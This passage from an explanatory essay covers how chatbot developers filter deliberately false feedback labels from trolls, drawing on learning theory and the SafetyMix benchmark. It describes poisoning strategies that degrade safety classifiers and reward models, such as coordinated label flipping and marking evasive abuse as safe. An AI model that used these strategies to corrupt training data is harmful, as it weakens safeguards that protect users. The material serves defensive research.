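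Errors also cluster by user, because a model trained on few messages about medicine, or few in a certain dialect, will be wrong repeatedly about the same people. Suppose it is wrong 10% of the time on four-fifths of helpers and 60% of the time on the rest. The average error rate is still 20%, but per-user removal now deletes about 13% of helpers, some twenty times as many as before, and nearly all of them are in the group with the 60% error rate.

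The example also assumes that all false labels are equally easy to spot, but trolls can choose messages that are hard for the model to classify, such as cruel ones without swear words. Real users vary in how much they contribute, and the binomial figures are far less favourable for users with few labels or for trolls who flip fewer labels.

A better judging model would help all three methods, and it need not come from k-fold training. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared ways of finding wrong labels in image and tabular data, including k-fold training and single training runs. Using folds did not consistently help. The most reliable method trained one model on all the data, averaged its predictions for each example over the whole run, and measured how far the highest-scoring other label exceeded the given one. The average includes some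 predictions made before the model memorized the false labels. A developer could compute a user's record from these scores with one training run instead of k, though the paper did not test this on trolls or group labels by user.

### Choosing the threshold

The developer has to choose θ for the two methods that delete whole users, and both α and a cutoff for soft PURR. The choice makes a large difference. This table uses the original ten-label example, with a judging model that is wrong 20% of the time:

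| θ | Trolls removed | Helpers removed | False labels left per troll, per-user removal | False labels left per troll, per-user+example removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98% | 12% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 94% | 3.3% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 81% | 0.6% | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 0.1% | 3.0 | 0.9 |

The best setting for θ depends on the model's error rate and on the trolls' habits, and the developer knows neither. Lowering θ from 0.5 to 0.4 can remove two-thirds of the surviving false labels while expelling about 3% of helpers. But if the model is wrong a third of the time, a θ of 0.4 expels 21% of helpers.

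Developers usually try several settings. For each one, they filter the data, train a classifier on what is left and measure its error on the validation set. They then keep the setting with the lowest error. The k-fold predictions can be reused, but each setting needs a new classifier. Ju and colleagues chose their settings on the validation set, and averaged soft PURR over five runs instead of ten because there were so many combinations. Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, criticizes this as "two layers of validation", one to judge the users' labels and another to tune the filter that judges them.

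But the validation set also contains trolls' labels, so a classifier that correctly classifies a cruel message as unsafe is marked wrong whenever a troll has labelled that message safe.

Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, work out when such a set can still identify the best model. In the simplest case, every label has the same chance η of being wrong, and all wrong labels are equally likely. With c possible labels,

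measured error = true error × (1 − c·η/(c − 1)) + η

For two labels and η = 0.4, which matches the pollution in Ju and colleagues' main test, the expected measured error is 0.2 × true error + 0.4. A classifier with a true error of 10% has an expected measured error of 42%, and one with a true error of 20% has 44%. The better classifier still has the lower expected measured error, but the gap has shrunk from ten percentage points to two. If half the labels are false, the gap disappears, and if more than half are false, the worse classifier looks better.

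A two-point gap is hard to detect with Ju and colleagues' validation set of 24 messages. A single message changes the measured error by more than four points, and the sampling error on a figure of 42% is about ten points. Detecting the difference between these two classifiers takes nearly fifty times as many labels when the labels are polluted as when they are clean.

Tuning θ on the corrected validation set also has a problem, because the model that corrects the labels was trained on the filtered data. If a badly chosen θ lets the trolls' labels dominate some topic, the model will change the validation labels on that topic to match, and the bad θ will score well.

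#### Errors in one direction

The formula does not hold when false labels mostly point one way, as when trolls mark abuse as safe. Suppose ten of 100 validation messages are unsafe, and trolls have marked four of those ten as safe. One classifier finds all ten unsafe messages and raises three false alarms. Another calls everything safe. The first makes seven errors against the polluted labels and the second makes six, so the developer would choose the second, which misses all ten unsafe messages.

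Giving the safe and unsafe groups equal weight, as Ju and colleagues do in their final test, exposes the useless classifier in this case. Equal weighting helps less when trolls mislabel only one kind of unsafe message, because a classifier that has learned their error can still do well on both groups.

Toner and Storkey prove that the simple pattern of label errors is the only one with the general guarantee. In one example, they trained decision trees on data in which 42% of the labels had changed in a fixed direction, and chose the tree's depth by its accuracy on equally polluted data. The chosen tree was 18 percentage points less accurate on clean data than the best one.

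Toner and Storkey's experiments with neural networks were much more encouraging. They used the validation set to decide when to stop training, and tested this on ten polluted image datasets with six loss functions. In 93% of cases, stopping on polluted labels did as well as stopping on clean ones, or the difference was within the spread between runs. Several of the datasets had errors that were mostly in one direction. Toner and Storkey admit that their theory does not explain this success, and they warn that the method needs plenty of validation data. Deciding when to stop is also an easier task than choosing among filters that leave different people's data in the training set.

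#### Tuning on real people's mistakes

Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025), in *crowd-hpo*, tested a closer equivalent with labels from real people. They tried 50 settings for each of 13 methods for learning from crowdworkers, most of which estimate each worker's accuracy. Settings chosen using the crowd's own labels came fairly close in performance to those chosen using true labels, and were much better than the defaults.

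One way to score a setting was to give more weight to workers whom the method had judged accurate. No single score was best for every method, and the safest approach was to rank the settings by several scores and average the ranks. The same could work for θ and α, with the validation labels of suspected trolls counting for less, although the filter being tested would also be the one flagging those trolls.

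The study's 35 datasets are seven variants each of five labelling projects, so the evidence is narrower than it first appears. The workers were also mostly people making mistakes, not trolls with a common aim. Herde and colleagues note that noisy validation can be misleading when errors are systematic or samples are small. Trolls produce systematic errors, and a new chatbot with few ratings has only a small sample.

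#### Avoiding polluted validation data

The most reliable solution is to pay for some clean labels. A few hundred would be enough to distinguish error rates of 10% and 20% in the earlier example. Xu and colleagues, who used per-user removal on BlenderBot 3's thumbs ratings, also collected 22,928 ratings from paid crowdworkers. A small part of a set like that could be used to choose θ, if it covers the topics trolls are interested in.

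A developer can also choose how much data to remove instead of choosing a threshold. Pickler and colleagues compare detection methods this way, with each method flagging as many examples as there are wrong labels. If a spot check suggests that 15% of users are trolls, the developer can rank all users by their disagreements and remove the worst 15%. This gives no way to set α, and if the developer overestimates the share of trolls, the filter will remove honest users' data even when the ranking is perfect.

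### When several people rate the same message

Every method so far uses a model to identify suspicious labels. If several users label the same message, the developer can compare their labels with each other instead. Ilagan proposes this partly because cross-validation needs many helpers, and a large group of trolls who agree with each other can overwhelm it.

Ilagan's method, latent class analysis, ignores the text of the messages. It assumes that the messages fall into two hidden groups and that each user has a fixed probability of marking a message in each group as safe. The algorithm starts with a guess at these probabilities and uses it to estimate which group each message belongs to. It then re-estimates the probabilities from the groups, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. The result shows which users label messages similarly, but not which users are honest. To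 decide that, Ilagan assumes that the larger group of messages is the safe one, as it should be if the chatbot behaves well most of the time.

Once the method identifies a consistent liar, it can learn from that person's labels by reversing them, because most of them are false. Ilagan simulated 50 users who labelled 200 messages, with five users per message. When 90% of users were trolls who flipped 95% of their labels, the method recovered the true labels with high accuracy and always beat a majority vote. When the same share of trolls labelled at random, it did poorly, and sometimes worse than the majority vote, because random labels have no pattern to reverse. Ilagan lacked the computing power to compare the method directly with Ju and colleagues' filters.

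Ilagan estimates that the method also needs about five times as many labels from each user. For a chatbot, privacy is the greater obstacle, because users usually rate their own conversations and the company would have to show these to strangers.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) combines a similar estimate of each person's reliability with truly soft weighting. Several annotators compare each pair of responses and choose the better one or declare a tie. The method estimates how often each annotator gives each answer when the true preference is for the first response, for the second or for neither. An annotator's reliability score, q, is their average chance of giving the correct answer across these three cases. The method then picks the more likely winner of each pair, drops probable ties and gives the remaining pairs different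 weights in preference tuning.

The weight depends on how far reliable annotators agree. Let P be the share of the vote for one response, with each vote weighted by the voter's q and ties left out. The agreement, s, and the final weight are

s = 1 + P·log₂P + (1 − P)·log₂(1 − P)

weight = ½ · (tanh(s/λ) + 1)

The agreement is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. The developer chooses λ, which controls how quickly the weight rises with agreement. With λ at 0.5, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.98, and a three-to-two vote among equally reliable people gets 0.53. If the three in the majority have a q of 0.9 and the other two have 0.4, the weight rises to 0.71.

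Huang and colleagues report better results than with standard preference tuning, but they designed the method for honest annotators who disagree. Its weights are high for use against trolls. Since s is never negative, every pair that stays in the training set has a weight of at least 0.5. A pair on which reliable people split evenly still has about half the influence of a unanimous one.

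## Why knowing who sent the data helps

Tracking who sent each example makes trolls easier to spot, and it can also lower the error a developer is able to guarantee. If an attacker controls a fixed share of the data and the developer doesn't know who sent what, no training method can guarantee an error below a certain level, even with unlimited data. If the developer does know and most users are honest, that limit disappears, provided each user supplies enough examples.

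### One anonymous pile

Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a learner that receives examples one at a time, each with probability α of coming from an attacker. The attacker knows the correct answers and the learner's internal state, and can submit anything. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error rate below α/(1 − α), which is about 11% when α is 10%.

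The proof relies on two situations that produce the same data. Suppose sarcastic insults make up a ninth of honest users' messages, and honest users mark them unsafe. Honest users supply 90% of the data, so these messages are 10% of the total. The attacker supplies the other 10%, all of it sarcastic insults marked safe. The learner then gets as many "safe" labels as "unsafe" ones on these messages. The data would look the same if the messages were harmless, with honest users marking them safe and the attacker marking them unsafe. Collecting more data doesn't break the tie, and a learner that guesses wrong will misjudge a ninth of honest users' messages.

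Random mistakes don't create such a floor as long as most labels are correct, because they cancel out in the long run. The attacker forces a tie with only 10% of the data by concentrating that 10% in one place.

The attacker in *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) is more powerful. It sees the whole dataset before choosing which examples to replace, so it can delete honest examples as well as add false ones. The error floor rises to 2α, which is 20% when α is 10%. If a fifth of all messages are sarcastic insults, relabelling half of them uses up the attacker's 10% and again leaves a tie between correct and incorrect labels.

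Both floors assume that the finished model always gives the same answer to the same message. A model that picks a label at random for each tied message is wrong on only half of them, whichever label is true. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proved that randomized answers can halve Kearns and Li's floor, to 5.6% when α is 10%, and lower the 20% floor to 15%. If the attacker can change labels but not messages, which is closer to what a troll with a thumbs button can do, the floor is 10%. More data doesn't bring any of these figures to zero.

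### Comparing users with each other

Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, studied data grouped by sender. There are N sources, here users, and each sends m examples. A share α of the users, less than half, are hostile. They can coordinate, read everybody's data and know exactly how the developer will filter it. The honest users draw their examples from the same distribution, meaning that they send the same mix of messages and have the same labelling habits.

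The filter has three steps:

1. The developer measures the discrepancy between every pair of users.
2. The developer trusts a user whose discrepancy from at least half of the other users is below a threshold.
3. The developer trains on all the data from trusted users and discards the rest.

The discrepancy between users A and B is

disc(A, B) = max over h of |err_A(h) − err_B(h)|

Here h is any classifier that the developer's training method could produce, and err_A(h) is the share of A's examples that h labels differently from A. If some classifier disagrees with 10% of A's labels and 70% of B's, the discrepancy is at least 0.6. When the discrepancy is close to zero, every such classifier does about equally well on both users' data, so replacing one user's data with the other's would hardly affect training.

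Honest users pass because they are in the majority and, given enough examples, their data is all close together. A troll can pass only if their data is close to that of at least half of the other users, at least one of whom must be honest. A troll whose data is close to an honest user's can't do much harm, so the developer doesn't have to identify every troll or even know what share of users are trolls. The threshold depends on how much two honest users' data would differ by chance, and it shrinks as m grows.

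### More users or more data from each

If k of the users are honest, the trained model's error exceeds the best possible by at most something of the order of

1/√(km) + α/√m

The first term is the ordinary sampling error from km honest examples. The second is the attack term. A developer who learned from a single honest user would have a sampling error of about 1/√m, and the attack term is α times that. With 10% of users hostile, the figures are:

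| Users | Examples from each | Sampling term | Attack term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 | 0.032 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

Reaching a million examples by recruiting a hundred times as many users does not change the attack term, as long as trolls remain 10% of the total. Collecting the million examples from the original 1,000 users instead cuts the term to a tenth. Adding users does help if the number of trolls stays fixed, because the fraction of trolls, α, then falls.

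The attack term depends on the amount of data per user because trolls can hide within the chance variation between honest users. Suppose honest users give a thumbs up to half of all responses. Over ten ratings, a typical honest user's share of thumbs up will be about 16 percentage points above or below 50%, so a troll who is 16 points above doesn't stand out. If 10% of users are trolls who do this, they shift the overall share by 1.6 points. With 1,000 ratings per user, the typical variation is 1.6 points, and those trolls can shift the overall share by 0.16 points if they stay within it.

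The table shows how the error scales but doesn't give its size, because the rate leaves out constants and logarithms. In Konstantinov and colleagues' full formula, with 1,000 users, ten examples each and 95% confidence, one part of the attack term is already 1.35. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative at ten examples per user. Reducing that part to 0.1 would take about 1,800 examples from each user.

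Discrepancy is hard to measure with so little data, so a sharper proof would not fully solve this. If the developer describes each message with 25 numbers, a simple linear classifier can usually fit any labels on 20 different messages. It can therefore match all ten of one user's labels and none of another's, which makes the discrepancy between almost any two users 1, the maximum. Per-user removal can work with ten labels because it compares each user with only one classifier, the judging model. But it misses any troll whose labels match that model's, including trolls whose errors it has learned.

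The rate also assumes that the trolls control a fixed set of accounts, which is true if they sign up for their own. If an attacker instead reads everyone's data before choosing which accounts to take over, the attack term in the proof rises to ⁴√α/√m, or 0.18 in the first row of the table. Konstantinov and colleagues suspect that a better proof would lower it.

### What the developer loses by merging

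Restricting trolls to their own accounts protects the developer only if the developer also uses the account information. Konstantinov and colleagues constructed a learning problem for a developer who merges all the data and ignores who sent it. Whatever method the developer then applies, and however many examples each user sends, trolls have more than a one-in-20 chance of causing an error above α/(8(1 − α)). With α at 10%, that threshold is 1.4%.

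The trolls in this proof count the honest examples of some rare kind of message and add the same number with the opposite label. The two sets of labels cancel out when all the data is merged. Grouping the data by account shows that the false labels come from users who send only that kind of message.

Per-example removal ignores who sent the data, so this result applies to it however good the judging model is. It also applies to a company that unlinks ratings from accounts before filtering the ratings. But the positive result does not automatically extend to per-user removal, which uses account information only after training its judging model on the merged data.

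Trolls can do some damage even when the developer keeps every user's data separate. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that, however many users there are, trolls have more than a one-in-20 chance of causing an error above α/(8m), where α is the fraction of users who are trolls and m is the number of examples per user. With 10% trolls and ten examples each, this error bound is about 0.1%. Suppose 1,000 users send ten messages each, and 0.5% of honest messages concern a rare topic. About 44 of the 900 honest users will mention it. The 100 trolls have enough accounts to copy those 44 users' complete records, changing only the label on the rare message. The developer then can't tell which set of records is honest. If the developer guesses wrong, the model will mislabel every message on that topic, though these are only 0.5% of all messages.

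This floor falls in proportion to 1/m, while the filter's guaranteed attack term falls only in proportion to 1/√m. If each user sends four times as much data, the floor drops to a quarter of its value, but the attack term drops only to half. The best achievable result for classifiers could lie anywhere between the floor and the guarantee.

### Learning frequencies from untrusted batches

For a simpler task, the upper and lower limits nearly meet. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, wanted to learn how often each of several outcomes occurs, such as which word people mean when they make a certain typing error. Each person contributes a batch of m samples, and a share α of people can send anything. Unlike Konstantinov and colleagues, they let honest people differ. Let v be the furthest that any honest person's frequencies can be from the target,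 adding up the differences over all outcomes. Qiao and Valiant found a method with an error of the order of v + α/√m. They also proved that no method can get below

2v + α/√(2m)

more than half the time, even with an unlimited number of people. With 10% of people hostile and ten samples each, the floor is 0.022 if honest people are all alike. If v is 0.05, the floor is 0.122, and 0.1 of that would remain however much each person sent. Modest differences between honest people can therefore matter more than the trolls.

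Qiao and Valiant's method is impractical because it estimates the frequency of every possible group of outcomes, and each additional outcome doubles the number of groups. The proof also covers only values of α below 1/900. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) gives a faster algorithm with a somewhat weaker guarantee.

All these guarantees fail once half the users are trolls, because the trolls can then send exactly what honest users would send if the truth were different. The BlenderBot 3 deployment, with about 30% trolls, was within this limit. Ju and colleagues' main test, with 50%, was just outside it, but filtering still helped because the trolls flipped their labels at random instead of coordinating, and most labels were correct.

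Qiao and Valiant mention that when trolls may be in the majority, the developer can accept a short list of possible answers instead of one, or obtain a small amount of verified data.

### Weighting people instead of removing them

A developer who can estimate how reliable each person is doesn't have to choose between keeping and deleting their data. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked out how to estimate reliability for patient records, where observers may disagree and nobody knows the true answer. Their model gives each observer a probability of recording each answer, given each possible true answer. The algorithm alternates between estimating these probabilities and estimating the true answers, as Ilagan's latent class analysis does. Huang and colleagues apply the same model to preference pairs.

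The error rates determine how much each vote should count. If there are two equally common answers and a person is wrong with probability e on both, their vote has a weight of

log((1 − e)/e)

Someone who is wrong 5% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and someone who is wrong 40% of the time gets 0.41. If two of the less accurate people mark a message safe and one of the more accurate people marks it unsafe, there is an 89% probability that the message is unsafe, although a majority vote would call it safe. A person who is right only half the time gets a weight of zero, which has the same effect as removing their votes. Someone who is wrong 90% of the time gets −2.20, so their vote counts for the opposite answer.

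Dawid and Skene's approach needs several people to label the same item, which rarely happens in private chats. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, 2017) replaces the other people with a model. The algorithm estimates each worker's quality from their disagreements with the current model, retrains the model using those estimates, and repeats. This works with one label per example. It resembles a weighted form of per-user removal and shares its weakness against large groups of trolls who agree with each other.

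Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate reliability from comparisons between pairs of items. In their model, the probability that a person prefers item w to item l is

σ(β·(r_w − r_l))

Here r is the quality of an item, β is the person's reliability, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. An ideal rater has a β of 1, someone who clicks at random has 0, and someone who reverses their true preferences has −1. If w is 2 points better, these three people choose it 88%, 50% and 12% of the time. Shejole and colleagues estimate r and β together without trusted answers, and report that the method still works well with random and hostile raters.

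But multiplying every r and every β by −1 leaves all these probabilities unchanged. So, as with Ilagan's method, the developer can't tell from the data alone who is honest, and has to assume that helpers are the majority or check some answers independently. The method also estimates a separate quality for each item, so it works better for a fixed set of responses that many people compare than for a chatbot that writes a new response every time.

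#### Using a trusted dataset

Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, compare each source with a small trusted dataset instead of with other sources. They measure the discrepancy dᵢ between source i and the trusted data, then choose weights wᵢ that add up to 1 and minimize

Σ wᵢ·dᵢ + λ·√(Σ wᵢ²/mᵢ)

where mᵢ is the number of examples from source i. The first part favors sources that resemble the trusted data. The second favors spreading the weight over many examples, which reduces sampling error. Take two sources with 100 examples each and discrepancies of 0.1 and 0.3. With λ at 4, they get weights of 0.69 and 0.31. With λ at 2, the closer source gets all the weight. As λ becomes very large, every example counts equally regardless of who sent it. Konstantinov and Lampert choose λ by cross-validation on the trusted data, so trolls have no influence over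 the labels used for tuning.

Comparing each user with a trusted set also takes much less computation than comparing every pair of users. When there are two possible labels, the developer can estimate the discrepancy between two datasets by flipping the labels in one and training a classifier on both together. For 1,000 users, comparing them with a trusted set takes about 1,000 training runs, while comparing every pair takes nearly 500,000.

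Konstantinov and Lampert tested the method on Amazon reviews of 957 products. For each product, they used 100 of its reviews as the trusted set and 100 reviews of each remaining product as an untrusted source, and trained a classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The average error was 28.9% with weighting, 30.1% with the trusted reviews alone and 31.2% with all the data merged. The gain was small, but it shows that weighting can extract useful information from what honest people write about different things.

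The benefit was clearer when most of the data was bad. Konstantinov and Lampert divided pictures of animals into 60 groups of 500, kept one group as the trusted set and corrupted some of the others, for example by shuffling the labels or blurring the images. When they corrupted 50 of the 59 untrusted groups, weighting was significantly better than merging everything in 468 of 510 tests and than using the trusted group alone in 442. It was never significantly worse than either. However, they did not design any of the corrupted groups to evade the weighting, and 500 examples is far more than most chatbot users would rate.

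### Where chat data breaks the assumptions

A nurse and a programmer ask a chatbot about different things, so the discrepancy between them may be large even if both rate every response fairly. A strict threshold would exclude honest people with unusual interests, and a looser one would admit more trolls. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Mingda Qiao about sources that send different kinds of input but agree on the correct labels. A developer can still learn a good model for each honest source, but cannot reliably learn one good model for all of them, which is what most chatbot companies want.

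Honest users also disagree about which responses are good. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind preference tuning, assuming that all raters have the same preferences can bias the reward model. Giving each person a single reliability score helps only partly, because someone who rates medical answers well may be worse at rating poems.

The amount of data per user varies too. If 900 helpers send ten ratings each and 100 trolls send 90 each, the trolls are 10% of users but supply half the ratings. The developer can restore the balance by using at most ten ratings from each user, though this also discards extra ratings from any helper who sends more. Users who send only one or two ratings are harder to judge because there is almost nothing to compare. Konstantinov and Lampert's formula allows for this by giving less weight to the source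 with fewer examples when two sources are equally close to the trusted data.

Finally, the theorems apply to accounts rather than people, and accounts are easy to open. If one attacker opens 900 accounts alongside 900 helpers, α reaches one half, and a filter that compares users with each other no longer has any guarantee. Comparing each account with trusted data does not depend on an honest majority, but the trusted data has to cover whatever subject the attacker chooses.

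## The SafetyMix comparison of filters

The guarantees for filters that compare users are almost uninformative when each user sends only ten messages. Ju and colleagues tested their own filters in that range with SafetyMix, a benchmark they released in 2022. It combines real messages with simulated users, so the researchers know which labels are false and can count how many each filter finds.

The task is to sort messages into safe and unsafe. For each run, Ju and colleagues draw 200 training messages and 24 for validation, and assign them to users who contribute about ten each. This gives about twenty users, half of them helpers and half trolls. After filtering, they train a classifier with 128 million parameters on the remaining messages and test it on 1,000 correctly labelled messages, 900 safe and 100 unsafe. They average the results over ten runs, or five for soft bootstrapping and soft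 PURR.

The error rate weights the two groups equally, so a classifier that labels everything safe has an error of 50%. When all the users are helpers, training without a filter gives an error of 4%.

### Easy and hard messages

The messages come from *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019), which collected offensive messages from crowdworkers in two ways. In the standard method, workers wrote messages that they considered unacceptable in a friendly chat with a new online acquaintance. In the adversarial method, they earned points in a game by writing offensive messages that an existing classifier marked safe. The researchers then retrained the classifier on those messages and ran the game again. From the second round on, workers had to get messages past both the original classifier and the latest one.

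Workers who played the game mostly avoided swearing. About 18% of the standard messages contain a word from a list of obscenities, compared with 2.6% of the adversarial messages from the first round and 1.2% from the third. Annotators who read 100 messages of each kind found that the adversarial ones more often contained negation (23% against 12%) and figurative language (19% against 11%), and more often required knowledge of the world (14% against 8%). One adversarial message used the phrase "snakes hiding in the grass", in which no single word is offensive.

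Training on standard messages prepares a classifier poorly for adversarial ones. Dinan and colleagues trained a classifier on all their standard data, and its F1 score was 88.0 on standard offensive messages but 41.8 on adversarial ones. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number, here out of 100.

Dinan and colleagues asked workers only for offensive messages. They took the safe messages for both halves of the pool from an existing collection of small talk between strangers. So only the unsafe messages in the adversarial half are difficult, although Ju and colleagues describe its safe messages as difficult too. Using small talk probably makes the whole task easier, because people chatting about their hobbies write differently from people trying to offend. This may be one reason why 200 examples are enough for a 4% error.

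### Six kinds of troll

Helpers in SafetyMix send standard messages and label every one correctly. Each run then adds one kind of troll:

| Troll | Messages sent | Labels given | False labels among the 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 80% flipped | 80 |
| Master | Adversarial | 80% flipped | 80 |
| Lazy | Standard | 80% replaced at random | 40 |
| Safe | Both kinds | Always "safe" | about 50 |
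| Unsafe | Both kinds | Always "unsafe" | about 50 |
| Gaslight | Adversarial, unsafe only | Always "safe" | 100 |

The last column follows from the other entries, assuming exactly 100 messages from trolls. A lazy troll has only 40% false labels because a random label is right half the time.

The figures for safe and unsafe trolls depend on how many of their messages are unsafe. Ju and colleagues drew the messages from a pool that was 10% unsafe, but their detection results make sense only if the training samples were about half unsafe. With 10% unsafe messages, a safe troll would label 90% of messages correctly, so a filter that deleted all the safe trolls would have a precision of about 10%. The reported precision of per-user removal against safe trolls is 48%.

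### Error after filtering

The table gives the final classifier's error for each method. "Perfect removal" means the researchers used the true labels to remove every bad example and nothing else.

| Method | Standard | Master | Lazy | Safe | Unsafe | Gaslight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 31% | 29% | 16% | 21% | 22% | 21% |
| Soft bootstrapping | 24% | 28% | 19% | 16% | 19% | 21% |
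| Per-example flipping | 23% | 20% | 11% | 18% | 17% | 29% |
| Per-example removal | 19% | 18% | 8% | 20% | 21% | 31% |
| Per-user removal | 23% | 23% | 13% | 20% | 21% | 38% |
| Per-user+example removal | 12% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 10% | 28% |
| Soft PURR | 15% | 14% | 9% | 17% | 21% | 30% |
| Perfect removal | 8% | 5% | 6% | 5% or 6% | 5% or 6% | 5% |

For perfect removal, the exact figures are 6% against safe trolls and 5% against unsafe ones.

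Per-user+example removal deletes the worst users, then the suspicious labels of everyone else. It has the lowest error of any filter against every kind of troll, though per-example removal ties with it against lazy trolls. Against standard trolls, error is 31% with no filtering and 8% with perfect removal, and per-user+example removal closes most of that gap.

Plain per-user removal does much worse. It ties with per-example removal against safe and unsafe trolls, and is four to seven points worse against the others. *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Meta's paper on the chatbot itself, reprints only the results for helpers alone and for standard trolls, and concludes that methods using user-level behaviour work best. That is true of the combined method and soft PURR, which also judge the individual message. But deleting users on their record alone left an error of 23% against standard trolls, the same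 as flipping suspicious labels without looking at users.

Meta used the plain version on BlenderBot 3's thumbs ratings, and Xu and colleagues report that it raised the reward model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%.

User records help least against lazy trolls. Random labels give the judging model no wrong rule to learn, so it can recognize most false labels one at a time. Per-example removal brings the error down to 8%, two points above the error with perfect removal. Removing all of a lazy troll's examples also discards more good data, since most of their labels are correct.

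Whether it is better to flip or remove suspicious labels also depends on the type of troll. Removal works better against standard, master and lazy trolls, while flipping works better against safe and unsafe trolls. Soft bootstrapping, which mixes the labels with the model's own predictions, is second only to the combined filter against safe trolls, but it is worse than no filter against lazy trolls.

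### Finding more false labels did not always help

Ju and colleagues also report how well each filter detected bad examples. Each cell gives precision, then recall. Flipping and removal share a row because they flag the same labels.

| Method | Standard | Master | Lazy | Safe | Unsafe | Gaslight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-example | 57% / 68% | 55% / 63% | 56% / 91% | 52% / 49% | 59% / 56% | 29% / 12% |
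| Per-user | 67% / 69% | 68% / 64% | 53% / 59% | 48% / 95% | 52% / 95% | 100% / 63% |
| Per-user+example | 54% / 83% | 55% / 79% | 46% / 86% | 40% / 96% | 44% / 97% | 68% / 63% |
| Soft PURR | 52% / 95% | 55% / 84% | 39% / 96% | 23% / 6% | 56% / 27% | 22% / 7% |

For standard trolls, who supply about 80 false labels, these figures show what each filter left in the training set. The counts are approximate because they come from averages over several runs.

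| Method | Messages left | False labels left | False share | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200 | 80 | 40% | 31% |
| Per-example removal | 105 | 26 | 24% | 19% |
| Per-user removal | 118 | 25 | 21% | 23% |
| Per-user+example removal | 77 | 14 | 18% | 12% |
| Soft PURR | 54 | 4 | 7% | 15% |
| Perfect removal | 120 | 0 | 0% | 8% |

Soft PURR left the cleanest data of the four filters but removed nearly three-quarters of the messages, including about 70 with correct labels. The combined method left more than three times as many false labels but produced a slightly better classifier, perhaps because it kept more examples with correct labels.

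That trade-off cannot explain why per-user removal did worse than per-example removal. Per-user removal left more messages and a smaller share of false labels, so its classifier should have been at least as good. One possible reason is that its remaining false labels were more concentrated among certain users. When per-user removal misses a troll, all of that troll's false labels stay in the data, even those the judging model flagged, whereas per-example removal takes out some from almost everyone. But it is unclear why this would matter to a classifier that does not know who sent each message.

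Soft PURR found only 6% of the safe trolls' false labels. It removed about 13 of the 200 messages, but about ten of those had correct labels, so the share of false labels stayed at about a quarter. Surprisingly, the error still fell from 21% to 17%.

Per-user removal, by contrast, found 95% of the safe trolls' false labels, but the error fell only from 21% to 20%. Its precision was 48%, which is close to the maximum for a filter that deletes whole users, because about half of a safe troll's labels are correct. The filter must have deleted nearly all the trolls and hardly any helpers. About 100 messages remained, with two or three false labels among them.

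A training set like that should produce a good classifier. Perfect removal of the gaslight trolls also leaves about 100 messages, all from helpers, and gives an error of 5%. The combined method leaves about 80 messages and two false labels from safe trolls, and gives an error of 10%. The 20% error for per-user removal therefore probably has a cause other than the labels left in the training set.

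### The gaslight failure

Gaslight trolls send only hard unsafe messages and mark them all safe. With these trolls in the data, every filter raised the classifier's error, from 21% with no filter to between 28% and 38%. Soft bootstrapping, which removes nothing, left the error at 21%.

Per-example removal found just 12% of the false labels, which Ju and colleagues reasonably attribute in part to a lack of correctly labelled examples. The helpers send only standard messages, so every hard unsafe message in the training set comes from a troll and has a false label. Dinan and colleagues' classifier did badly on adversarial messages after training on standard ones, so the judging model would struggle even without the trolls' influence.

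It may also explain part of the increase in error. Per-example removal, the combined method and soft PURR each discarded 25 to 30 correct labels from helpers. A judging model that has learned from gaslight trolls to classify offensive messages as safe would reject mostly the helpers' "unsafe" labels. If about half of the helpers' messages are unsafe, there are only about 50 such labels, and losing half of them could easily make the final classifier miss more abuse.

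Per-user removal deleted only gaslight trolls (100% precision) and discarded no correct labels. It removed 63 of the 100 false labels, which reduced their share of the training data from a half to about 27%. Yet it raised the error by 17 points to 38%, the highest in the comparison. Removing all 100 false labels lowered the error by 16 points.

A lack of correctly labelled hard messages doesn't explain this, because perfect removal also supplies none. Averaging across runs doesn't explain it either. If the filter found every troll in about six runs out of ten and none in the rest, its average error should lie between the 5% of perfect removal and the 21% of no filter.

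The validation set is a plausible cause. If it has the same mix of users as the training set, about 12 of its 24 messages are unsafe but labelled safe, so a classifier that misses most abuse can score well on it. Unfiltered training also uses this set to decide when to stop, so the extra damage would have to come from choosing the threshold and relabelling the validation messages, which happen only with filtering. This could also explain the poor result of per-user removal against safe trolls. Checking this would require separate figures for missed abuse and false alarms in each run, but the published tables combine them.

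The test also doesn't measure the harm that gaslight trolls are most likely to want. All 1,000 test messages are standard ones, so the 21% error without a filter shows only how much the trolls' false labels hurt the classifier on ordinary messages. Its error on messages like the trolls' own could be much higher. The error after perfect removal, 5% on the standard messages, could also be much higher on those messages, because perfect removal leaves the classifier with no hard unsafe messages to learn from. Master trolls also use adversarial messages, which may be why they raise the unfiltered error slightly less than standard trolls do, to 29% rather than 31%.

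### How much twenty users can show

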